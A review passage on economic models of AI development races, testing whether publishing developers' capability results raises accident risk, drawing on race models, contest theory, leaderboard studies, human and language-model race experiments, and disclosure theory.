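If openness builds trust between rivals, the resulting drop in enmity could offset the risk of letting them see how close they are. By the model's formulas, when μ is 4, public information with an enmity of about 0.34 is as risky as private information with an enmity of 1. Starting from an enmity of 1, openness would therefore need to reduce enmity by about two thirds to offset the added risk. Publishing capability results alone seems unlikely to achieve such a large reduction.

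### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every precaution slows development, but the seat belt example showed that this is not true of all safety work. In comments for an online reading group's post, *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage added that systems that work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He was discussing the race model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought too simple to fit reality well and valued mainly as a way to examine assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues are similarly cautious in the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which draws lessons for safe development only if the results hold in more realistic models.

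A more serious limitation for the question of transparency is that each team chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game for firms making once-and-for-all decisions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. Such teams could also respond to a rival's restraint, but in a single round no team can slow down on condition that a rival does the same, or speed up again if the rival breaks its word. The model therefore includes the danger of seeing that a rival is close but leaves out a major possible benefit of transparency, the ability to check that the rival is holding back.

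The model also excludes luck. The team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference, so when two teams are tied, even a tiny cut in safety by one of them decides the race.

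## How luck and the size of the gap change the result

The 2013 model leaves out luck, so when teams are level, a tiny cut in safety greatly raises a team's chance of winning, and making the cut is always worthwhile. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, describes this jump as a cliff. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that ignorance makes the model safer because it smooths out the cliff. Shah thought that real races mostly have no such cliff, since nobody is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture much of the value. If so, letting developers learn a little more about one another is probably not a problem.

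The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that changes gradually. For two equally safe developers, its rule is that a small cut in safety pays only if

(percentage fall in the chance of a safe outcome) / (percentage rise in the chance of winning) < e,

where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a cut that makes a safe outcome 4 percent less likely must make winning more than 8 percent more likely. Everything then depends on how much a cut in safety improves the chance of winning.

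### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the 2013 model's two-team race but let luck affect who wins. If the two scores, each equal to capability minus safety, are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

The number m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the developer with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20.

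When two teams are level, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by mε/4. Each of those extra wins is worth es, and the team had a one-half chance of winning anyway, so the cut costs it ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = 2 / (me),

up to the limit of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level teams take every precaution if m is about 2.2 or lower. The table gives the accident risk at that enmity when both teams know the size of the lead.

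| Decisiveness m | Teams are level | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |
| No luck | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of revealing capabilities, and both appear in the table. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to gain an edge when they learn they are close. When m is 5 or more, the risk is much higher for equally capable teams than for teams one point apart.

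Luck greatly reduces the danger of a close race, but it also lets a reckless laggard win sometimes. When m is 2 and the lead is 1, the leader takes every precaution. The laggard chooses a safety level of only 0.72 because it will probably lose whatever it does. It still wins 19 percent of the time, and those wins account for the 5 percent risk.

The table supports only part of Shah's argument. There is no cliff when m is 5, but two teams that know they are level still face a 56 percent risk. A smooth race is safe only if luck matters a lot. Another commenter on the post doubted that cliffs were the main problem, and suggested modelling the race as hundreds of rounds in which each investment in capability brings more money and power. A developer then has reason to favour capability in every round, even if no single round decides the outcome.

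### Whether luck makes public information safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare public with private information by averaging the risk over all the gaps that might occur. In their main example, μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Private information is riskier when m is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. With the same μ and enmity but no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent under either condition.

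The proposed explanation is that close rivals respond strongly to luck. Under public information, the most dangerous races are between teams with almost equal scores, and in those races even a moderate amount of luck removes much of the reward for cutting safety. Under private information, weak teams create most of the danger. They do not know how close their rivals are, so a little more luck changes their choices less.

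However, the paper's formula for private information fails a simple check. When μ is close to zero, all teams have nearly the same capability, so they have nothing to learn and every information condition should produce the same safety level. With an m of 5 and an enmity of 0.9, the formula for teams that know nothing gives 0.44, which matches the result for teams that know they are equally capable, but the formula for private information gives 0.30.

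The formula appears to calculate the chance of winning from capabilities when it should use scores. Scores lie closer together than capabilities do. This makes no difference without luck, because the stronger team wins either way. With luck, the size of the gap in scores affects each team's chance of winning, so the formula makes weak teams look more desperate than they would be.

The error changes which condition is riskier. At an m of 5, the printed formula puts the risk under private information at about 40 percent, slightly above the 39 percent under public information. A numerical solution based on scores puts the private-information risk at about 30 percent. In this example, luck makes both conditions safer, but public information remains riskier at a level of decisiveness where the paper reports that private information is riskier.

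This weakens the policy advice that Emery-Xu and colleagues draw from the model. In their plain-language summary, they suggest that public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. The corrected numbers support a narrower claim, that revealing capabilities does less damage when luck matters more. In the same summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

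The decisiveness of the AI race is also hard to estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search through a wide space of ideas and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. AI development involves both kinds of work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) includes a similar sensitivity parameter but does not measure it. Instead, it assumes how much developers race and calculates the sensitivity that would produce that behaviour. This also requires assuming the size of the prize, because the assumed behaviour determines only the product of the prize and the sensitivity.

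*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same win formula but writes m as 1/σ, where σ measures technological uncertainty. In its main case, a country has a safety level of 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ), which is about 1.3 when σ is 0.5 and 4.5 when σ is 0.1. The same sacrifice of safety can therefore be nearly pointless or very tempting, depending on σ, which nobody can observe directly.

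### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The 2013 model counts only the winner's safety, but a developer that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average,

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. At 1, only the winner matters, and at 0.5, both matter equally.

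Lowering γ raises the risk in their model, because each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If it wins, part of its safety now depends on its rival. If it loses, its precautions help to make the rival's success safe, but a bitter enemy puts little value on that success. For two level teams, the safety level becomes

s = 2[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (me).

When m is 5 and enmity is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces each team's safety from 0.44 to 0.24 and raises the risk from 56 to 76 percent.

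A second reason is that the loser is usually the weaker team, which tends to take fewer precautions. Weak teams become more careful when their safety counts even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this opposing effect is too small to offset the others. Their result matters for disclosure because a lagging team that learns it has almost no chance of winning may still be dangerous if it keeps running experiments.

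### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases from the Cold War, one for each combination of information and gap.

| Case | Information | Gap with a capable leader | Risk they assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| US–Soviet space race | Public | Small | High |
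| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race as their main historical argument for openness. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

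The case illustrates the danger of false boasting more than that of secrecy. In the model, when information is private, a state is uncertain about its rival, but it knows roughly how capable rivals tend to be and nobody lies to it. The United States, by contrast, badly misjudged Soviet capability, and Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Secrecy mattered because it made their boasts hard to check. The lesson for AI developers is therefore about verified disclosure, since a rival's unsupported claims of progress could do the same harm as Khrushchev's.

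The timing is also a problem for the argument. Fear of being behind can't explain most of the US build-up, because it came after the United States knew it was ahead. The arsenal grew from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965.

The space race began in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik I. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme, but he did after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This is good evidence that a rival's visible success can speed up a programme that is close behind, but weaker evidence about accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a failed American satellite test in December 1957, but acknowledge that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races.

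South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its programme did not provoke rivals into building their own weapons, which fits the idea that secrecy can prevent a race. But the table classes the gap as small, although South Africa was far behind the two superpowers. South Africa also had other reasons for secrecy, since discovery could have brought isolation or retaliation. The main danger secrecy averted was the spread of weapons, rather than an accident caused by too little safety work.

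Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed not to build them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries know they are too far behind for a race to be worthwhile. But the treaty also gives them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that broke it would risk strong retaliation. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. In that model, the laggard holds back partly because it knows the size of the gap, but also because of what it receives.

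The four cases show that the model's account is plausible in places, but they do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination and had no common measure of safety effort. The missile and space races also involved the same rivals at the same time, so it is hard to attribute any difference in behaviour to the difference in information.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than an even one, whereas the models discussed so far treat close races as more dangerous. In its model, two states compete over many rounds, and each always knows how much the other has learned. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The first state to deploy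 successfully wins.

Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Let L be the chance that deploying now ends the race, whether by success or by disaster, and let d be the chance of a disaster. Compared with losing, a success gains the laggard e and a disaster costs it 1 − e. Its expected gain from deploying is

(L − d)e − d(1 − e) = eL − d.

The gamble is worthwhile for the laggard when eL is greater than d. In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys its best version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If L is 0.5, a laggard that expects to lose would gamble at any enmity above 0.22. In the full model, the laggard may also catch up by waiting, so the exact threshold differs, but the incentive to gamble still depends on both enmity and L. A laggard has little reason to gamble if it has almost no chance of success or hardly minds losing.

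Catching up can make such a laggard safer. In the same example, a state that has caught up can deploy the weaker version with only a 1 percent chance of disaster, because it now understands that version better. Catching up therefore lowers the shared risk if the laggard was going to gamble anyway, but raises it if the laggard was going to wait, because two states are now willing to deploy where previously at most one was. These results are for the safest equilibrium available, so states that fail to coordinate on it could face more risk.

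The two models give different results because progress has a different effect in each. In the 2013 model, extra capability makes a team safer only by giving it a lead or a better chance of one. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, extra knowledge also makes a given version of the technology less dangerous. Which description suits AI better probably depends on the hazard. A developer with more experience may be better at finding faults in a model of a given strength, but it can also build a stronger model that nobody yet understands.

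In the model, transparency is dangerous when a capable and hostile developer learns that it is behind. Publishing capability scores would not necessarily help such a developer catch up safely, because scores do not reveal methods.

There is some experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who raced in pairs. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a participant who won or tied would lose all their earnings from the task to a setback.

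The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the two were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a participant was ahead went with roughly 26 percent lower odds of an unsafe choice. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out participants' first moves. It also did not hold after rounds in which the participant alone had played unsafe.

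These findings came from exploratory analysis, after the data did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. The setback harmed only the participant who suffered it, so the experiment did not include a shared disaster. Participants could always see their opponent's position and previous move, so the results suggest how people react to a visible gap, but not whether they would have been more careful if the gap had been hidden.

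## What contests and leaderboards show about rank information

Economists have long studied whether contestants should see the standings during a contest, mainly to advise organizers. An employer that offers a promotion to its best salesperson, or an agency that offers a prize for the best design, usually wants contestants to work as hard as possible.

An AI regulator may want the disclosure policy that draws the least effort from developers. If developers gain speed by skipping safety tests, the policy that draws the most effort may also cause the most accidents. This reasoning fails when the extra effort doesn't affect safety, as when a developer hires more engineers and keeps all its tests. It also fails when the effort goes into safety. For example, a public ranking of how well models resist misuse would push developers to improve their safeguards, so more effort would mean less risk.

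Besides working harder or slacking off, contestants who see the standings can gamble on an option with a bigger payoff and a higher chance of failure, or raise their scores without improving what the scores measure. Studies of effort therefore provide little evidence about risk-taking, and studies of either provide little evidence about the gaming of scores.

### Effort in close races

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models research races in which progress depends partly on luck. In its main model, competitors work harder as the gap between them narrows, and the leader works harder than the follower. This suggests that news of a close race would raise effort and news of a large gap would lower it.

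Accident risk in the 2013 race model also peaks when teams are level, but in that model the follower cuts safety more than the leader. The difference arises because contest models usually treat effort as a burden whether a competitor wins or loses, whereas in the 2013 model cutting safety harms a team only if it wins. The likely winner therefore has the most to lose from cutting it. A result about effort may not hold for corner-cutting, even if both make a team faster.

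Participants in laboratory experiments have not closely followed the predictions about effort either. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model in a patent-race experiment. Tied competitors invested more as they neared the end of the race, but investment mostly did not vary with the gap between competitors as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind. The evidence that closeness by itself raises effort is therefore weaker than the theory suggests.

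### How the cost of effort changes the answer

Even if contestants do work harder when they learn that they are close, they may slack off when they learn that they are not. Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, worked out which effect is larger in a contest with two stages. A contestant's score in each stage is effort plus luck, and the higher total wins. The organiser sees the gap after the first stage and has committed in advance to a rule for what to reveal about it. Both contestants then choose the same second-stage effort a, given by

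c′(a) = E[φ(gap) | what the organiser revealed].

Here c′(a) is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the added cost of slightly more effort, and φ is the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning. This rate depends on the gap between the contestants and on how much luck matters. If luck follows a bell-shaped distribution, φ is highest when the contestants are level.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the contestants are equally likely to be level or far apart after the first stage. Let φ be 0.64 when they are level and 0.16 when they are far apart. If the marginal cost of effort a is a², contestants who learn that they are level choose an effort of 0.8, and those who learn that they are far apart choose 0.4, for an average of 0.60. Contestants who learn nothing respond to the average φ of 0.40 and choose √0.40, or about 0.63, so hiding the gap slightly raises average effort.

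The table repeats the calculation for other marginal costs. It also shows the total cost that each contestant bears in the second stage.

| Marginal cost | Average effort, gap revealed | Effort, gap hidden | Average cost, gap revealed | Cost, gap hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.096 | 0.084 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| √a | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.089 | 0.043 |

Aoyagi proves more generally that if marginal cost rises with effort a at an increasing rate, as a² does, the organiser gets the most effort by revealing nothing. If it rises at a decreasing rate, as √a does, revealing everything is best, and if it rises at a constant rate, the policy makes no difference. First-stage effort is the same under every policy as long as the two contestants behave alike.

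The last two columns matter more for safety. Suppose effort stands for the speed a developer gains by cutting safety, and the cost of effort stands for the accident risk it takes on. In the first row, revealing the gap lowers average effort but raises average risk from 0.084 to 0.096. Developers make large cuts when they know they are level, and the risk this adds is greater than the risk avoided when they know they are far apart and make small cuts. Revealing the gap also raises average risk in the other two rows.

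This happens whenever the cost of effort is proportional to aᵏ with k above 1. Contestants' chosen cost is then proportional to φ raised to the power k/(k − 1), which is greater than 1, so a φ that varies with the news gives a higher average cost than a steady φ with the same mean. A regulator therefore can't simply do the opposite of what a contest designer would do. In the first row, both would hide the gap.

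The comparison with safety is still loose, because Aoyagi's contestants bear only the burden of their own effort, whereas a disaster harms everyone. The model also assumes that the prize is attainable. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, drops that assumption and has participants learn from one another's progress whether a project is feasible. News of the standings reduces their uncertainty but can discourage those who are behind. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026) find that a designer who wants the most effort should withhold feedback early on and then reveal each success immediately. If effort in an AI race means cutting safety, this suggests that a quiet period followed by instant announcements could be dangerous.

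### Learning how strong a rival is

Contestants may also want to know how strong a rival is before anyone competes, which is closer to learning its capability. Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, studied a contest between one contestant whose valuation of the prize is known to everyone and another whose valuation is private. A contestant competes harder if it values the prize more or finds effort easier. They found that when the private valuation can take only two values, an organiser gets the most total effort by revealing either everything or nothing about it.

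Suppose each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Everyone knows that A values the prize at v, but only B knows whether B values it at 1 or 4, which are equally likely. If both know B's valuation w, total effort is vw/(v + w). If A does not know it, A has to choose a single effort x, with

√x = v × E[1/√w] / (1 + v × E[1/w]),

and total effort averages √x × E[√w].

If v is 4, total effort averages 1.29 when B's valuation is hidden and 1.40 when the organiser reveals it. A strong contestant tries hard on discovering an equally strong rival, which more than makes up for the effort lost when the rival turns out to be weak. If v is 1, total effort is higher when the valuation is hidden, at 0.69 compared with 0.65, because a weak contestant that discovers a strong rival eases off, and the rival can then ease off too. If v is 2, total effort is the same under both policies.

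Whether news of one developer's strength speeds up a race may therefore depend on who hears it. A capability report that discourages a small laboratory could spur on a large one. Developers may also learn about their own prospects from the report. Ederer points out in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* that when ability makes effort more productive, workers learn from feedback how productive they are as well as where they rank. A developer that sees its approach doing well against others has a reason to invest more in it, whatever the size of the gap.

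### Leaderboards and effort in prediction contests

Public leaderboards offer a practical test of some of these ideas. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The contests averaged about $30,000 in prizes and 894 teams. Because all of them had a leaderboard, they estimated a model of when teams submit another entry or quit, then simulated the same contests with each team seeing only its own scores.

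In the simulations, a leaderboard raised the number of entries by about 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent on average. Stronger teams accounted for most of the extra entries. The leaderboard helped most when entries were costly relative to the prize, because teams without one then tended to stop too early. It also helped more when strong teams' scores varied widely, since the lead changed often and trailing teams had more reason to continue. In about a fifth of the contests, though, the best score was lower with a leaderboard.

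Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial. They divided 220 students into 44 five-person contests. Each contest lasted ten days and had a $50 gift card as the prize. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. Those contests received about 39 entries on average, compared with 8 in the others, and their best scores were also higher. About the same number of students in each group submitted at least one entry.

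The trial is good evidence that feedback can greatly increase effort. But participants in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, so the trial can't separate the effect of seeing rivals' scores from that of seeing one's own. The simulations do separate the two, and their effect is much smaller. It is probably a better guide to how AI developers would act if they could no longer see their rivals' results, because developers would still test their own models.

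*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2025) shows that, in theory, a public leaderboard can lead contestants to make fewer attempts and produce a worse winning result when the contest has a fixed end date. Kaggle contests also have fixed end dates, so the simulated gains depend on the details of those contests. AI development has no fixed end date and no organiser who sets the prize.

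An extra Kaggle entry takes a team time but does not endanger anyone. If AI developers responded to rankings in the same way, they would build more capable models sooner. That could raise accident risk if safety work failed to keep up, but contestants in the simulations and the trial had no way to sacrifice safety.

### Rank and risk-taking

Weightlifting shows deliberate gambles more clearly, because athletes announce each weight before they try to lift it. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete had three attempts at each of two kinds of lift. Only the best successful attempt of each kind counts, so announcing a heavier weight increases both the possible gain and the chance that the attempt adds nothing.

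Athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An athlete in sixth place announced about 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would in first place, half the average increase between attempts. Risk-taking declined further down the ranking, and below seventeenth place it was no different from the leader's. This pattern fits the earlier condition that laggards gamble only when they have a real chance of catching up.

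Athletes were at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Leaders had more reason to try hard, so Genakos and Pagliero think they probably failed more often because of psychological pressure. If the staff of a leading AI developer also made more mistakes under pressure, a visible lead could raise accident risk without anyone choosing to take more risk. However, lifting a weight is very different from running a safety programme.

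Every athlete could see the announcement board, so the study compares athletes at different ranks, not athletes who knew their rank with athletes who didn't. An athlete's rank typically moved by about six places within a single competition, which let Genakos and Pagliero separate the effect of rank from that of ability fairly well. Their data can't directly show what athletes would have done without the board.

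*Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) tested the effect of rankings on investment decisions more directly, in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings led underperforming professionals to take more risk but did not have this effect on students, who responded only to tournament incentives.

An earlier draft, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), reported that anonymous rankings increased risk-taking among 204 professionals, and that attaching money to the rankings did not increase it further. The draft attributes the effect to a desire for a positive self-image. If people at AI developers care about rankings in the same way, a leaderboard could encourage risk-taking even when the commercial stakes are small. The difference between professionals and students is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, and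 about experiments that use members of the public in place of developers.

Contestants who are behind do not always take more risk. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment in which professional teams competed over two stages with clear incentives. The data did not support the prediction that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage, or the predictions that leaders would benefit from extra motivation or sabotage their rivals. Together, these studies suggest that a visible deficit can encourage risk-taking, especially when the contestant is close enough to recover, but they don't provide a rate that applies to AI developers.

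### AI races played by people and by language models

In an experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026, participants took the role of rival technology companies, a framing that the sports and finance studies lack. The participants saw each other's moves, positions, earnings and accumulated risk of a setback. The groups differed only in the maximum setback risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

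Participants chose unsafe development about 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, possibly in part because the unsafe option always paid more in the current round and also improved the chance of winning a 100-unit prize, far more than a participant could earn from any single round.

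The weak link between falling behind and choosing unsafely also depends on the method of analysis. In a simpler analysis, which assumes position has the same effect whatever both participants had just done, those further ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Unsafe development moves a participant forward faster, so the people in front include many who were already inclined to choose it. Comparing leaders with followers therefore mixes the effect of position with the effect of that inclination.

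Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Across the first five rounds of two-player races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for humans. Human choices were also more varied than those of any single model, so a model with an average similar to the human one could still play quite differently.

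The effect of position depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When told to play a risk-seeking executive, it chose unsafely 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest, as above, that this is because unsafe choices put players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, without such instructions, chose unsafely about 85 percent of the time in any position.

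The instructions affected the models' choices more than the standings did. Changing the description of the executive from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This makes it hard to treat a model's play as evidence of how a company would react to a rival.

Models may also misunderstand the race. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they mainly compared with people, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. This is a good reason to check comprehension before interpreting a model's choices, but it reveals little about the larger models, which did not take the test.

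As in the human experiment, all players saw the public state of the race before choosing, and the researchers did not vary this. A direct test of transparency would hide rivals' progress from each other in randomly chosen pairs, keep the payoffs the same, and include a disaster that harms both players.

### Rankings that reward selective testing

The studies so far treat a contestant's score as a fair measure of performance. To keep scores fair, Kaggle's organisers calculate public leaderboard scores from one part of the test data and choose the winner using another part, whose results stay hidden until the end. Teams do not know which data belong to which part, so fitting an entry to the public scores may not help in the final ranking. In the 57 contests studied by Lemus and Marshall, the eventual winner was first on the public leaderboard 29 times and in the top three 45 times.

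Rankings of AI models have often lacked this protection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. It found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

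A developer that tests several versions of a model and reports only the best result can raise its score even when every version is equally good. If measurement error follows a normal distribution, the highest score among 27 equally good versions will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that adds about 20 points, which could change the order of closely ranked models. If the versions do differ, the developer also learns which one voters prefer, but that version may not be better at the abilities rivals want to know about.

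Singh and colleagues recommended that the website limit the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores after submission. Publishing the number of versions tested would also help, since readers could then estimate how much of a high score might be due to selection.

Selective testing affects safety through what rivals infer from the scores. In the earlier example, seeing a rival's similar benchmark score raised a developer's estimate of the chance that the two were level from 20 to 69 percent, enough to make it skip the safety test. That estimate assumed that a similar score would appear only one time in ten if the two were not level. If selective testing raises this to three times in ten, the correct probability is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43 percent. At 43 percent, the developer does best to run the test if it expects its rival to do the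 same.

A developer that takes the score at face value would still believe the 69 percent figure and skip the test. Gaming is therefore most harmful when rivals underestimate it. If they know how common it is, they treat the ranking as weaker evidence, which in this case makes it easier for both developers to keep testing.

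## What a voluntary disclosure tells rivals

Selective testing changes what a published score means. Developers also choose whether to publish anything, and both customers and rivals can draw conclusions from that choice.

### What silence reveals

Suppose a developer knows its score on a test, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. It can publish the score with proof or stay silent, and it wants customers to think it capable. If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume an average score of 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that silent developers average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Because customers can check any published score, they take silence as a sign of a low one.

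Unravelling stops early if publishing puts a developer at a disadvantage. The developer might have to pay for an outside audit, or a rival might react to what it publishes. If the disadvantage is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers scoring above 20 publish and the rest stay silent. Customers assume that silent developers average 10, so a developer with exactly 20 ends up with 10 either way.

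Other public information also affects what people infer when someone discloses nothing. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could disclose a fact that a public signal partly revealed. When the signal was more favourable, participants disclosed less, and receivers who were told nothing guessed higher. The signal sometimes left receivers less informed than they would have been without it. The loss was greatest when the signal was accurate enough to shift beliefs but too noisy to replace disclosure. AI leaderboards may have a similar effect, since a developer that already ranks well has less need to publish its own test results.

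Competition can also lead companies to withhold information. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, a study of the pharmaceutical industry, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13 percent less likely to report its clinical trial results. So when a company doesn't report results, outsiders can't be sure that the results were bad.

Rivals can infer from a developer's silence that its capabilities are weak only if developers want to look capable. A developer may prefer to look less advanced than it is if it fears that a rival would speed up its own research after learning of the developer's progress. In that case, a silent developer could be more capable than its rivals think.

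### Discouraging a rival or provoking it

Whether news of progress provokes a rival may depend on how far the rival has got. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses its level of effort, which sets its rate of breakthroughs, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, but it can't prove that it hasn't made one.

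The table gives a firm's effort when both firms always know each other's progress, assuming the patent is worth 1, effort e costs e²/2 a year, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Learning of a rival's breakthrough discourages a firm that has made none, because its chance of winning has fallen, but encourages a firm that has made one, because the two are now level and close to the end of the race.

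When firms can keep their progress private, a successful firm has to guess whether its rival is still behind and how soon it will catch up. Whether the firm reveals its success depends on αr/v, a measure of research difficulty in which α scales the cost of effort, r is the discount rate and v is the value of the patent. Below about 0.11, firms never reveal a breakthrough, because they expect the rival to catch up soon. Above about 0.17, the first firm to succeed reveals it immediately. In between, firms reveal with some probability. Once one firm has revealed its success, the other never reveals its own, since the news would make the first firm work harder.

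A larger prize lowers αr/v, so firms competing for a very valuable prize have little reason to announce progress as a deterrent. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) similarly find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. In their model, disclosure also spreads useful knowledge, which Kocourek's model rules out. *Strategic Disclosure in Research Races*, by Chatterjee, Das and colleagues, also includes the risk that rivals copy what a firm discloses, but gives the firm an immediate reward for disclosing. AI developers can earn such rewards from customers and investors, so they may announce progress even when it doesn't deter rivals.

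Two recent papers, as Ding summarises them, also treat disclosure as a possible deterrent. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that the project is feasible, which encourages a rival, and that the leader is further ahead, which discourages it. Firms in their model disclose when the discouragement is stronger.

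### Why a developer might warn its rival anyway

A safety warning can be worth publishing even if it provokes a rival, because it also leads to better defences. In Ding's model, a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders repair the weakness, and a rival, which can only infer how advanced the developer is, decides whether to accelerate its planned schedule.

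In Ding's numerical example, an advanced developer has reached an important technical milestone, but its rival can still catch up. The developer finds a hazard 20 percent of the time. It has a 70 percent chance of being advanced if it has found a hazard, and a 10 percent chance if it has not.

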